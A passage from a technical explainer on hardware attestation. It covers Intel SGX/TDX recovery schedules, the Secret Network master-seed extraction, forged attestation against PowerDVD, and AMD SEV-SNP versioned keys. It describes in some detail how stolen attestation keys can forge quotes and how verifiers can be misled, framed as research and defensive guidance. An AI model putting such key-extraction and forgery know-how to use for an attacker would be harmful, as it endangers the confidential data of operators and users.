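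These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the researchers counted only products that eventually received a fix, so products that never got one do not lengthen the median. They did this because manufacturers sometimes remove old updates, and a fix that the search did not find may still have existed. Second, they measured when an update appeared on the manufacturer's website, not when owners installed it. The researchers could not see which BIOS versions people were running, but they suspect that many machines never got the update, since installing a BIOS is a manual job that manufacturers often advise against unless it is necessary.

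Genkin and Garman give a much longer range in their talk, 37 to 329 days after major SGX flaws. In the written study, that is the range of times manufacturers took to pass on Intel microcode updates of every kind, including those unrelated to security. The median across manufacturers was 61 days for all Intel microcode and 98 days for AMD microcode, so manufacturers passed on SGX fixes somewhat faster than other updates. The SGX fixes were still slow by the standards of ordinary software. An earlier study cited by van Schaik and colleagues found that developers had a fix ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of software vulnerabilities.

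Microsoft also distributes microcode through Windows, and it was often quicker than the board makers. It released updates within a week of disclosure for three of the six flaws, and its longest delay was 83 days. However, these updates could not restore attestation on EPID machines because they were loaded too late in the start-up process.

If the BIOS of the toy processor from the first section still contains version 1, the processor derives K₁ before Windows starts. When Windows loads version 2, the new microcode runs, but the processor cannot derive K₂ from K₁, so it keeps attesting as version 1. This happens at every boot because a processor loses its microcode updates when it restarts.

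In some cases the late update does not protect the enclaves either. For a different SGX flaw, Intel warned that loading the microcode through the operating system "will not provide the mitigation".

Installing the right BIOS did not always fix attestation. In late 2022, server operator CLauverjat described a Dell server that used the newer certificate-based attestation in *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*. Its microcode was more recent than Intel required and its owners had installed the relevant BIOS updates, but it still attested as out of date. CLauverjat found a BIOS setting that reset SGX to its factory state, and after the reset and a restart, the server attested with the expected verdict. The reset also destroyed the server's sealing keys, which made any data that enclaves had sealed on its disk unreadable, though CLauverjat had nothing important stored there. Intel's *Encountered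 Error*, a support article on the same problem, recommends the newest BIOS and this reset but does not mention the loss of sealed data.

### Secret Network: one key on every machine

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain together. On most blockchains, anyone can read every balance and payment. Secret Network encrypts this information and processes it inside SGX enclaves. In September 2020 it introduced private smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets automatically. By early October 2022 its market value was about $150 million.

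Van Schaik and colleagues explain that the enclave on every node held the same 32-byte master secret, the "consensus seed". Users encrypted their transactions with a public key derived from the seed, and the enclaves derived the matching private key to decrypt and execute them. Another key derived from the seed encrypted the account balances. The seed had not changed since the network began.

To obtain the seed, a new node published its public key and an attestation report on the blockchain. The existing nodes checked the measurement of its enclave and Intel's assessment of its hardware. If both were acceptable, they encrypted the seed with the new node's public key and published the result. The new enclave then sealed the seed on its own disk, so it did not have to attest again after a restart or an upgrade. Any node that had passed once could therefore keep the seed, whatever Intel later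 announced about its processor.

Many in the community wrongly believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the network's documentation required a feature found in Intel servers and none of the processors that Borrello and colleagues had attacked supported it. Rocket Lake, a recent line of small-server processors, was also vulnerable, and in practice the network admitted machines that were not servers.

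Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a Rocket Lake processor and registered it as a node. Joining did not require the deposit of about $35,100 needed to propose new blocks for the ledger, and Genkin and Garman put its cost at less than a dollar. Intel's service still trusted the machine in October, two months after disclosure. The network sent the machine the seed, which the researchers extracted using ÆPIC Leak. Andrew Miller, one of the lead researchers, told The Block that they had found "the master decryption key for the whole network" (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

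With the seed, the researchers could have read every private transaction since the network began and reconstructed users' balances and payment histories. To protect those users, they decrypted only their own transactions and a hidden image they had created for the purpose. They then signed a message with a key derived from the seed to prove they had it, and disposed of the key material. The seed did not let them steal funds directly or create new coins, because the network's consensus mechanism did not depend on SGX.

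### What the network could and could not repair

Secret Network's developers (2022) learned of the attack on October 3 and closed registration the next day by cancelling their own access key to Intel's attestation service. Without the key, new machines could not get the signed attestation report they needed to join. This also shut out machines with no flaw, but it did not depend on Intel changing any verdict.

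To reopen registration safely, the network needed a list of the EPID groups of vulnerable machines, which Intel had not published. Intel privately helped the developers and researchers identify these groups so that the network could reject them by number, a stricter check than the official verdicts provided. On November 2, an upgrade removed the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets, and the nodes could rejoin only after patching.

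These steps dealt with future nodes, but somebody might already have had the seed. The original design made the seed difficult to replace, and at the end of November the developers were still building a way to do so. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the network later moved to a new seed and that node operators deliberately erased the old one.

The new seed protects only new transactions. The encrypted records of old transactions are on a public ledger that anyone may have copied, and the old seed still decrypts those copies. The hospital in the first section had the same problem with patient records that someone might already have read. Secret Network's position was worse because every would-be attacker already had the encrypted data and needed only the key.

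An attacker also did not have to move quickly. Sgx.fail divides the attack into preparation and extraction. To prepare, someone had to register a vulnerable machine before October 4, which required no special knowledge. This left a sealed copy of the seed on the machine's disk, and the owner could extract the seed at any time, even years later. Some honest operators who owned affected computers may have made the same preparations by accident.

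Secret Network said it was confident that no data had leaked. By its count, fewer than 5% of the nodes that had joined were vulnerable. About 20 vulnerable machines had joined since ÆPIC Leak became public, including the researchers' own. The developers could link nearly all the others to known participants they considered honest.

This is reasonable evidence that nobody carried out a large and careless attack. It is weaker evidence that the seed is safe, since a single leak is enough to compromise it. Sgx.fail points out that an operator who already had a healthy node could have passed the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving a record on the blockchain. The developers considered this theoretically possible but implausible. Their count also covers only ÆPIC Leak, although MMIO Stale Data had been public since June and affected every generation of SGX processor that van Schaik and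 colleagues surveyed. The researchers advised users to assume that others might be able to read their past transactions.

### PowerDVD: accepting machines known to be unsafe

Secret Network had wanted a stricter verdict than Intel offered, while CyberLink, which makes the film player PowerDVD, chose to ignore the strict verdicts it received.

PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on computers. The discs are encrypted, and the film industry's licence terms require the player to hide the decryption keys from the user. PowerDVD did this with an SGX enclave on the customer's computer, which attested to a CyberLink server and then received the keys. The server also sent keys to machines with the status "group out of date".

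Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an old laptop processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow. They used this key to sign quotes for a copy of CyberLink's enclave that they ran as an ordinary program outside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the quotes as genuine and sent them real keys. They then played a normal Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer that had no SGX support. The fix for Foreshadow had been available for more than four years.

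CyberLink was careless with the keys, but its policy was understandable as business. Few people who buy a film player know how to update a BIOS. Few computers could run PowerDVD's disc playback anyway, because Intel had dropped SGX from its Core processors for home computers, beginning with the 11th generation, and CyberLink's customers depended on ageing machines. If CyberLink had required full updates, many customers would have lost a feature they had paid for.

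The hospital worries about a server's owner or an intruder, while the film industry worries about PowerDVD's own customers. A customer who wants to copy discs has a reason to leave a computer unpatched. As long as the server accepts outdated machines, copying can continue even if every honest customer installs the fix, because someone copying discs needs only one unpatched computer.

CyberLink eventually dropped Ultra HD Blu-ray playback. In its support article *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies on my new Intel*, the company says it is no longer feasible to support the feature on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It suggests that customers keep their older processors and check that any new version of Windows or Intel's drivers still supports SGX before they update. Customers who follow this advice may put off security updates to keep watching films. In *If you own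 PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*, forum user whatever_gong82 dates the removal of disc playback to a version that CyberLink released on January 25, 2024.

### Choosing between security and availability

A service that rejects unpatched machines loses users, but accepting them puts its secrets at risk. Van Schaik and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how long strict enforcement would lock users out. The six flaws they studied became public on five dates in two and a half years. If half of the affected products waited 52 days for a BIOS update each time, a service that rejected unpatched machines from the day of disclosure would have shut those products out for about 260 days in total, even if every owner had installed each update as soon as it appeared.

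The right choice depends on how much harm a leak would do and whether anyone could limit it afterwards. Secret Network's seed exposed years of financial history that nobody could make private again, which is a strong argument for strictness. A leaked film key can open discs already on sale, but the industry can withdraw the key so that it does not open later discs.

Van Schaik and colleagues therefore recommend that PowerDVD divide its customers into small groups with different keys. The Blu-ray system supports "traitor tracing", which identifies the key used to decrypt a pirated copy. CyberLink could then revoke that key and cut off only that group. This would let it keep accepting old computers at a lower risk, though it would not recover films already copied.

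For services like Secret Network, the researchers suggest using several keys instead of a single master key, and admitting new machines only by invitation after a serious flaw becomes public. Sgx.fail adds that the network could freeze registration automatically on the day of disclosure. In 2022 this would have stopped registration on August 9 instead of October 4 and kept out anyone who bought a vulnerable computer in response to the news. It would not have affected vulnerable machines that already had the seed.

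For those machines, van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to plan in advance how to remove data from hardware that ran the enclave before losing Intel's trust. Secret Network did this in November by deleting the secrets of the nodes it expelled. But deletion works only if the operator cooperates, because a dishonest one could have copied the sealed file beforehand. Changing the seed regularly would probably help more, since each stolen seed would then expose only a limited period of the network's history.

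Admitting nodes by invitation conflicts with the goal of a network open to anyone. After a later attack on SGX, Secret Network changed its seed again and restricted participation to a list of known nodes, with plans to admit new ones by vote.

Van Schaik and colleagues also wanted to take board makers out of the process. On its newer, certificate-based platforms, Intel had recently let the operating system load microcode and raise the SVN without a new BIOS, and the researchers asked for something similar on EPID machines.

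Finally, they recommended that developers press Intel for earlier enforcement, as they themselves had done with some success. Intel's schedule was much shorter after another SGX flaw, Downfall, became public in August 2023. According to Anjuna, relying parties could identify patched processors through attestation starting August 22, and Intel set enforcement for September 19.

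## Intel's recovery schedule in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, Intel had extended its grace period for unpatched machines from the six weeks it allowed for Downfall to 12 months for relying parties that keep its default settings. As of December 5, 2026, those relying parties still accept machines without fixes that Intel released in February, and will do so until February 10, 2027. They can switch to a stricter standard at any time.

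### Checking a quote without Intel

Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the successor to EPID, gives relying parties this choice. Intel now only supplies the verification collateral and no longer judges every quote itself. The relying party checks quotes with its own software or hires someone else to check them.

DCAP also covers TDX. Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections moves its analysis program into a TDX virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. The cloud company's hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and gives it processor time, but an Intel program called the TDX module sits between the two and prevents the hypervisor from reading the hospital's data in the machine's memory.

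Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, describes a TDX attestation process much like the one for SGX enclaves. A Quoting Enclave on the same server signs the virtual machine's report. This Quoting Enclave runs in SGX, so a TDX server must have SGX switched on. It also means that someone who steals the enclave's attestation key can forge TDX quotes as well as SGX quotes.

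Intel's terms of use forbid production systems from fetching verification collateral for every check, so operators cache it on each server or in one central place. The collateral expires 30 days after download. This limits how long a verifier that enforces the expiry date can rely on an old revocation list, but Intel's library also lets a relying party ignore that date.

### A certificate for each machine and version

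The full name of the certification key from the first section is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel issues a new PCK certificate for each TCB version. The certificate lists the SVNs of the machine's components, so the verifier can read them from a document Intel signed.

Many servers have several processors but attest as one machine. Their processors agree on shared platform keys, which Intel needs to issue a PCK certificate. The BIOS encrypts these keys for Intel and puts them into a file called the platform manifest, which the operator sends to Intel's registration service. According to the service's documentation, *Intel® SGX and Intel® TDX Registration Service for Scalable Platforms*, Intel checks that the manifest comes from a genuine platform that it has not revoked. Servers of this type have to register even if they contain only one processor.

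An operator that lets Intel store the shared keys can request later certificates with just the machine's identification number. Otherwise, the operator has to keep the manifest and send it with each request. But storing the keys at Intel adds to a collection of secrets whose theft would compromise many machines at once.

After a recovery that changes firmware in the BIOS, the operator has to register the machine again, obtain a new PCK certificate and put it in the cache. These steps are easy to miss because the fix protects the machine without them. But if the cache holds only the old certificate, the machine keeps attesting at the old version, because patched firmware can still compute the keys of older versions.

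### From version numbers to a verdict

*Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, by Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, defines a TCB level as a list of components with an SVN for each. Intel publishes a table of levels for each type of processor, with the newest level first, and gives each level a status and a date. A machine matches a level if each of its SVNs is at least as high as the level requires. The verifier checks the levels in order and returns the status of the first one the machine matches. A machine that matches no level fails.

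The table below has invented numbers and only three components. Real tables have up to 16, plus the enclave that certifies attestation keys. The last two columns give each level's status before and after a recovery.

| Level | Microcode | Start-up module | Certifying enclave | Status before | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 13 | Not yet in the table | Up to date |
| B | 4 | 2 | 13 | Up to date | Out of date |
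| C | 3 | 2 | 11 | Out of date | Out of date |

Suppose the hospital's server has microcode 5, start-up module 2 and certifying enclave 13. Its start-up module is too old for level A, so the verifier checks level B next, where all three numbers are high enough. Under the new table, the server is out of date despite having the newest microcode, because a high number for one component cannot make up for a low number for another. Once the cloud company installs a BIOS with start-up module 3 and fetches the new PCK certificate, the server matches level A.

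Under the old table, the server counted as up to date without the new BIOS. A verifier that still uses the old table would accept the server today, and nothing would indicate to it that a newer table exists.

For TDX, the verifier also checks the version of the TDX module, which it reads from the quote, and combines the two results. The main verdicts are these:

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
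| UpToDate | Every component is at the version that the table requires |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The enclave's own code must include a defence that the verifier cannot see |
| ConfigurationNeeded | A setting on the machine may weaken its protection |
| OutOfDate | At least one component lacks a required fix |

Intel also uses combined statuses, such as OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded. A fully patched machine can lose its "UpToDate" status because of hyper-threading or other settings. Intel's published list also includes integrated graphics and a processor voltage control that the BIOS has left unlocked.

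### Early and standard collateral

Intel numbers its recoveries and puts the number in each table, so a verifier can tell which of two tables is newer. When a recovery begins, Intel publishes the new table as "early" collateral, which becomes "standard" twelve months later. Verifiers receive the standard version by default.

Relying parties can also request a recovery by number. Scott_R_Intel illustrates this option with the case of two recoveries within 12 months, which soon happened. In December 2025, "early" meant TCB-R 20 and "standard" meant TCB-R 18, so a relying party that wanted to enforce TCB-R 19 had to request it by number.

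Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives the dates of the three latest recoveries on its schedule:

| Recovery | Disclosure and early collateral | Becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

In December 2026, a verifier on default settings therefore enforces TCB-R 20, so a server that lacks only the fixes of TCB-R 21 passes as up to date. Between February 10 and May 13, 2026, the default was still TCB-R 18, from November 2024, and default verifiers were three recoveries behind.

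TCB-R 21 addresses flaws in the TDX module that Intel (2026) rates as high severity. One of them could let an attacker who controls the hypervisor gain privileges that TDX is supposed to deny. TDX customers worry about this attacker because the cloud company runs the hypervisor. By December 5, these flaws had been public for 298 days.

On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw that might leak data from Xeon 6 processors with TDX. A second advisory that day (Intel, 2026) described a flaw that could let privileged software on several processor families gain further privileges. Microcode was available for both, and Intel wrote that it was planning another TCB recovery but gave no date. Intel had used similar wording in August 2025 about a flaw that TCB-R 20 covered.

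Until that recovery begins, even the strictest collateral does not require the new microcode. If Intel keeps to its 12-month interval, default verifiers will not require it before August 2027.

In a third advisory from August 11, Intel (2026) reported further high-severity flaws in the TDX module, in versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. TCB-R 21, the newest recovery on Intel's schedule, requires only version 1.5.24, so a server that meets it may still have these flaws. The advisory does not mention a recovery that would let a relying party check for them.

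### For and against the 12 months

Intel still argues for waiting because strict enforcement can shut down a service that worked the day before, since developers generally make their programs depend on an "UpToDate" result. Intel aims for two recoveries a year. Some require a new BIOS and a restart on every affected server, and a cloud company has to move its customers' work elsewhere during the restart.

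This supports a delay, but does not clearly justify one of 12 months. In 2023, Intel made new collateral the default about six to eight weeks after disclosure, roughly as long as board makers typically took to release updates in van Schaik and colleagues' study. A few months would give most makers time to release the update and operators some time to install it.

*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) explains that Intel had always signed several tables valid at the same time, but they used to be at most six weeks apart. For the March 2024 recovery, Intel kept an old table valid for up to six months after disclosure, and for the November 2024 recovery it extended the period to 12 months. Jethro Beekman works at Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software and in September 2024 told Intel about a problem with the longer delay.

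A verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell whether it had the newest table. The 30-day expiry date did not help, because Intel kept issuing fresh copies of the old one. If the hospital took its collateral from the cache of the cloud company it was checking, the company could supply the old table and put off its updates for a year without the hospital noticing.

In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of recovery numbers. The hospital can now compare the number in its table with the newest one on the list and reject the table if it is too old. This solves the problem for verifiers that make the comparison. Beekman urges everyone who runs a verifier to add this check, and everyone who hires a provider to run one to ask whether the provider has added it.

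Attackers also learn more during the delay because they can read the security reviews that help make the product safer. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), published one day after the TCB-R 21 disclosure, reports on a review that Google conducted with Intel of newer TDX functions, including the transfer of running virtual machines between servers.

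A relying party can be lenient without using the standard table. Intel's verification library returns the date of the level that a machine matched and the number of the recovery that the table is based on, so the hospital could use early collateral and still accept out-of-date servers for, say, 60 days. It could set a longer period for a program that handles appointment times than for one that handles diagnoses. Cloud companies that want a simpler method can load the old collateral into their cache the day before a recovery and keep it until it expires, which gives every program in the data centre up to 30 days.

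If the hospital uses early collateral and sets its own grace period, it can thus be as lenient as the standard table allows, while knowing which servers are receiving that leniency. The 12-month default mainly benefits relying parties that reject everything except "UpToDate" and have never chosen a table. It keeps their services running, but vulnerable machines still get the status "UpToDate", and these parties are probably the least likely to find out that the machines are vulnerable.

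### BIOS, microcode or TDX module

How long an operator needs depends largely on which component changes. The newer platforms offer two alternatives to the slow route through the BIOS.

| Kind of update | What the operator interrupts | What else attestation needs |
|---|---|---|
| New BIOS | The whole server, which has to restart | New registration and PCK certificate |
| Microcode at runtime, then EUPDATESVN | Every SGX enclave on the server | New PCK certificate |
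| TDX module at runtime | Nothing, if the hypervisor supports it | No new registration |

Some BIOS updates contain an authenticated code module, a signed Intel program that runs during start-up. These updates require a cold restart, in which the server loses power completely.

Loading new microcode into a running server is easy, but getting the attestation to reflect it is harder. Intel (2021) explains in a white paper that an enclave started under old microcode may have leaked its secrets before the update, so attesting that the new microcode had protected it would be misleading. The processor therefore records the microcode's SVN at the first use of SGX after a restart, and attests with that SVN even if the operator later loads newer microcode.

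An instruction called EUPDATESVN replaces the recorded number. It works only when the memory reserved for enclaves is empty, so that no enclave from the old version can be mistaken for one from the new. The operator loads the microcode on all cores, prevents anyone from starting new enclaves, closes the existing ones and clears their memory. If any page is still in use, EUPDATESVN returns an error, and the operator has to clear the page and try again. If it succeeds, the processor also generates a new key that encrypts any enclave memory moved out of the protected area. Users can then start their enclaves again.

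This lets the hospital re-attest after a short interruption instead of waiting for the board maker. If the operating system does not support EUPDATESVN, the operator can still avoid a new BIOS by restarting the server and having the system load the microcode before the first enclave runs. Neither method is enough for microcode that has to come from the BIOS.

The TDX module is even easier to replace. A feature called TDPRESERVING lets a hypervisor install a new module while the virtual machines keep running. Without it, the operator has to restart the server but does not need a new BIOS.

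A virtual machine that keeps running through a TDX module update also keeps any changes an attacker made to it under the old module. SGX updates avoid this problem because operators have to close every enclave, which removes any that an attacker tampered with under the old microcode. To be sure of a clean start, the hospital has to launch a new virtual machine, attest it, and replace any secrets that the old one held.

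The three recoveries required different updates on different processors. Fourth-generation Xeon Scalable servers needed no update for TCB-R 19, a new BIOS and TDX module for TCB-R 20, and only a new TDX module for TCB-R 21. The older Ice Lake servers, which support SGX but not TDX, were affected only by TCB-R 19, and their owners could install its microcode at runtime. Xeon 6 processors with "efficient" cores needed a new BIOS for both TCB-R 19 and TCB-R 20, so their owners faced two rounds of restarts within three months.

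### Faults in the recovery process

TCB-R 19 covered Indirect Target Selection, a flaw in how processors predict which instructions come next. Runtime microcode was enough to fix it on many processors, but Intel's new table mistakenly required a BIOS update. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel called the requirement "over-enforcing" and attributed it to an oversight in the changes of mid-May 2025.

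Ice Lake operators who had followed Intel's instructions by loading microcode at runtime and running EUPDATESVN could not get the best verdict. Intel planned to correct this for Ice Lake and some Coffee Lake processors on August 8, almost three months after the recovery began and four days before the start of TCB-R 20. The correction for other affected processors was due later. After the correction, operators had to obtain new PCK certificates, and anyone with a cache had to refresh it.

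The mistake affected only relying parties that had asked for early collateral or for TCB-R 19 by number. It did not reach those on default settings because Intel still had nine months to correct the table before it became standard. This is an advantage of the delay, though it left the testing to the customers who took security most seriously. The mistake also suggests that a strict relying party should keep a way to admit a machine by hand while Intel investigates a wrong verdict.

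When a machine is out of date, Intel's verification library also returns a list of the security advisories that apply to it. A relying party can use the list to make exceptions, for example by accepting outdated machines unless they lack the fix for a particular flaw. Another fault, starting with TCB-R 18, was that the library could leave advisories about the TDX module off this list. A relying party that made exceptions might therefore accept a machine with a flaw it meant to exclude. The fault did not affect relying parties that rejected every outdated machine, because the status and date were still correct.

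A corrected library was still months away when TCB-R 20 began, so Intel changed the collateral as a temporary workaround. This made the list of advisories complete when both the TDX module and other components were out of date. When only the other components were out of date, some advisories appeared twice, which was harmless. When only the TDX module was out of date, the list was still incomplete.

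Intel released the corrected library, version 1.24, in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published a medium-severity advisory about missing security information in versions 1.14 to 1.23, which appears to describe the same fault. The timing matters for TCB-R 21 because it changed only the TDX module, and the workaround did not help with servers that lacked only that fix. Relying parties that judge such servers by their advisories need the corrected library, which updating the servers does not provide.

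Other failures occur because recovery takes several separate steps. A patched server can attest as out of date because its operator has not registered it again, or because a cache still holds an old certificate. Once the registration tool has read the platform manifest, the BIOS does not offer the manifest again, so an operator who loses the file can only get a new one through a factory reset of SGX. The owners of the Dell server in the previous section also needed this reset.

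Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would shut down two older versions of the interface that verifiers use to download collateral on April 30, 2026, six months later than first planned. If a verifier still relied on those versions, its stored collateral would expire within 30 days. It would then have to reject good machines or rely on expired data.

### When a processor's support ends

All these recoveries depend on Intel still writing fixes for the processor. Intel withdraws support in two stages, and attestation eventually reflects both.

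The first stage is the end of servicing updates, when Intel stops providing fixes to the general market but may offer them for a fee. At the next recovery, Intel adds a notice to the list of security advisories in the processor's table. A relying party that reads the list learns that a server's future fixes may depend on whether its owner pays for them.

The second stage is the end of the servicing lifetime, when Intel stops assessing the processor for vulnerabilities. From the next recovery onwards, no machine with that processor can get a positive result, whatever its owner has installed. The owner has to replace the hardware to pass again.

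Intel applies both changes at the next recovery, not on the date itself. It notes that the new content appears first in early collateral, or in collateral that the verifier requests by the newest number. If a processor's servicing lifetime ended in March 2027 and the next recovery came that August, verifiers on early collateral would reject the processor from August 2027. Verifiers on default settings could accept it until August 2028, 17 months after Intel stopped looking for flaws in it.

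During those months, "up to date" would mean only that the machine had the last fixes Intel wrote. Intel announces end-of-support dates in advance, so an owner can plan for the rejection. The hospital can also record which processors its servers use and refuse them on the date support ends, without waiting for the tables to change.

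## AMD SEV: version-bound keys and their failures

AMD's first design for protected virtual machines had no working TCB recovery. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, keeps the encryption keys and handles attestation. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted the private keys that three first-generation EPYC server processors used to prove they were genuine. AMD had already published firmware that fixed the flaw they used, but customers could not go back to trusting SEV on these processors.

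### Why a firmware fix was not enough

The researchers had extracted the chip endorsement key, which the secure processor derived from a 32-byte secret in the chip's fuses. The derivation did not use the firmware version, so each processor kept the same endorsement key for life.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections moves its analysis program to an AMD server. An attacker with a stolen endorsement key, like one with a stolen SGX attestation key, can pose as a genuine server and receive the secret that the hospital sends. Here the secret is the key that decrypts the program's disk.

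To steal an endorsement key, an attacker had to load modified firmware once on one SEV machine, which did not have to be the one that ran the hospital's program. Loading it required either physical access or the ability to install a BIOS update remotely, depending on the board.

Even a patched server was at risk, because SEV lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine to another server. The sending server checks that the receiving one has a genuine endorsement key, then shares the keys that protect the exported memory. If the hospital's policy allowed such moves, a rogue administrator could present a stolen endorsement key and receive the hospital's data.

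Buhren and colleagues also describe a commercial motive. Hypervisors save memory by storing identical pages from different virtual machines only once, but encryption prevents this. A dishonest cloud company could charge for SEV, leave it off and fit more customers on each server.

AMD had several possible remedies, none of which was enough:

- Patched firmware did not stop the attack, because the chip accepted any version that AMD had signed. An attacker could simply reinstall the old one.
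- AMD told the researchers that an update could change a fuse setting so that chips rejected firmware signed with the old key. Customers could not have checked whether a server had made this change, and endorsement keys stolen earlier would still have worked.
- SEV let customers demand a minimum version of its programming interface. But the secure processor's own firmware enforced this demand, and an attacker who had modified that firmware could claim any version.

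Another security company had reported similar flaws in mid-2018. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five board makers and found no sign that AMD had withdrawn the old signing key.

The bug was ordinary, and with SGX's keys it would have belonged to class A. AMD would have raised the SVN, and the patched chips would have proved their new version with new keys. But SEV gave every firmware version access to the secret from which the endorsement key was derived. In the toy processor from the first section, this would mean giving every version R. A bug in any version could therefore expose a secret that no later version could replace, which turned a class A flaw into class C for each chip an attacker reached.

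Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the endorsement key in stages. The chip's permanent boot code would mix the version of the next program into the secret stored in the chip's fuses and pass on only the result. That program would then do the same with the SEV firmware's version. They accepted that the firmware would have more bugs and wanted customers to be able to trust a chip again after each one.

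### Several versions in one key

AMD published the first specification of SEV Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) in April 2020, and third-generation EPYC processors supported it from 2021. Its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) follows much the same idea as the 2019 proposal. On third- and fourth-generation processors, the key depends on four SVNs, for the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. Fifth-generation processors add the SVN of another boot component.

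The VCEK uses the one-way method described in the first section, with 255 as the highest version. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, reverse-engineered how the chip combines several SVNs. The chip applies a one-way function F to a chip secret 255 − b times, where b is the bootloader's SVN. It then "locks" the result with a slightly different hash and starts a new count for the next component.

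The lock matters because the chip could otherwise confuse one set of versions with another. Take a chip with only two SVNs, each of which can go up to 4, and a secret S. For bootloader 3 and SNP firmware 2, it calculates

A = F(S)

B = lock(A)

C = F(F(B))

and makes the VCEK from C. Without the lock, it would just apply F three times. Bootloader 2 with SNP firmware 3 would also take three applications, so both combinations would have the same key, and a server with the older bootloader could pass as one with the newer.

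The order of the components also matters to a verifier. Firmware that has the secrets for an old bootloader or operating system can calculate valid keys for that old component combined with any later SNP firmware, including versions that AMD has not written. Buhren and Krachenfels do not consider this a vulnerability, because the old component is itself insecure and is more privileged than the components with the higher SVNs, so its flaws could leak such secrets anyway. But the hospital has to check every SVN, because it could accept a forgery if it checked only the component that AMD fixed most recently.

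### AMD's key server

To check a VCEK, the hospital needs AMD's certificate for that chip and set of versions. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a server that creates each certificate on request. The request contains the chip's ID and SVNs. Each certificate is valid for seven years.

The specification is inconsistent about future firmware versions. AMD states in one place that the server rejects any SVN above the latest, but elsewhere invites customers to fetch certificates for firmware it has not yet released, so that they can upgrade without waiting.

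AMD's key server also issues certificates for old versions. Buhren and colleagues had suggested that AMD could stop doing this when it found a flaw, but instead the relying party has to set a minimum version. The server supplies a revocation list but no counterpart to Intel's signed table of acceptable versions, so the hospital has to copy the minimum SVNs from AMD's security bulletins into its own policy. This means that no vendor default keeps a flawed version "up to date" for 12 months, as Intel's does, but a hospital that never reads the bulletins could accept the flawed version indefinitely.

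Rejecting a single chip is awkward. Standard revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so such a list probably couldn't single out one chip. AMD could stop issuing certificates for the chip, but copies already downloaded would remain valid for years. Each certificate contains the chip's ID, so the hospital's best option is probably to keep its own list of bad chips.

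### One update, step by step

SEV-SNP lets a cloud operator replace the SNP firmware while virtual machines are running and roll back if the new version causes problems. The attestation report therefore contains several sets of versions. The current version is the one running, the committed version is the oldest the operator can roll back to, and the reported version determines which VCEK signs the report.

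AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the example of a server that moves from firmware 1.51.1 to 1.51.21. Suppose the old firmware has SVN 8, the new one SVN 9, and no other component changes.

| Step | Current | Committed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server starts with 1.51.1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The hypervisor loads 1.51.21 on trial | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| The hypervisor commits to 1.51.21 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
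| The hypervisor lowers the reported version for a while | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The hypervisor removes this setting | 9 | 9 | 9 |

During the trial, the fix protects the hospital's virtual machine, but the cloud company can still reload 1.51.1, so the server keeps signing with the version 8 key. The commit prevents the company from reloading 1.51.1, as *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation confirms, and switches the server to the version 9 key. In the fourth step, the company returns to the version 8 key but keeps the new firmware, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificate.

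Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a talk for AMD, advised relying parties to judge a server by its committed version and to treat the current version as information only. This works for an honest server but is risky if the old key has leaked. In the fourth step, the version 8 key signs a report that gives 9 as the committed version. Anyone who had stolen that key could sign the same report, because the signature proves only the reported version. After a flaw that exposes keys, the hospital should require both the reported and committed versions to be 9, although this will reject some honest servers during the changeover.

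The report also records the version that was running when the virtual machine started. The hospital can use this launch version to reject virtual machines that started on flawed firmware and kept running through the update.

### A key for a whole cloud company

Cloud companies can replace the VCEK with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a secret seed for each participating company and product line, and derives the VLEK from it for a given set of versions. AMD then encrypts the VLEK for one chip, and the company loads it onto that chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a certificate that names the cloud company but not the chip. AWS tells customers how to check a VLEK-signed report against AMD's root certificate.

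With a VLEK, the hospital learns whose server it is dealing with, which a VCEK certificate does not show. But the company's servers of the same product line and version share the key, so a leak from one would put all of them in doubt, as in Intel's EPID groups. AMD also has to protect its store of seeds, because anyone who stole one could calculate the keys for any version.

### The 2021 study: one chip, every version

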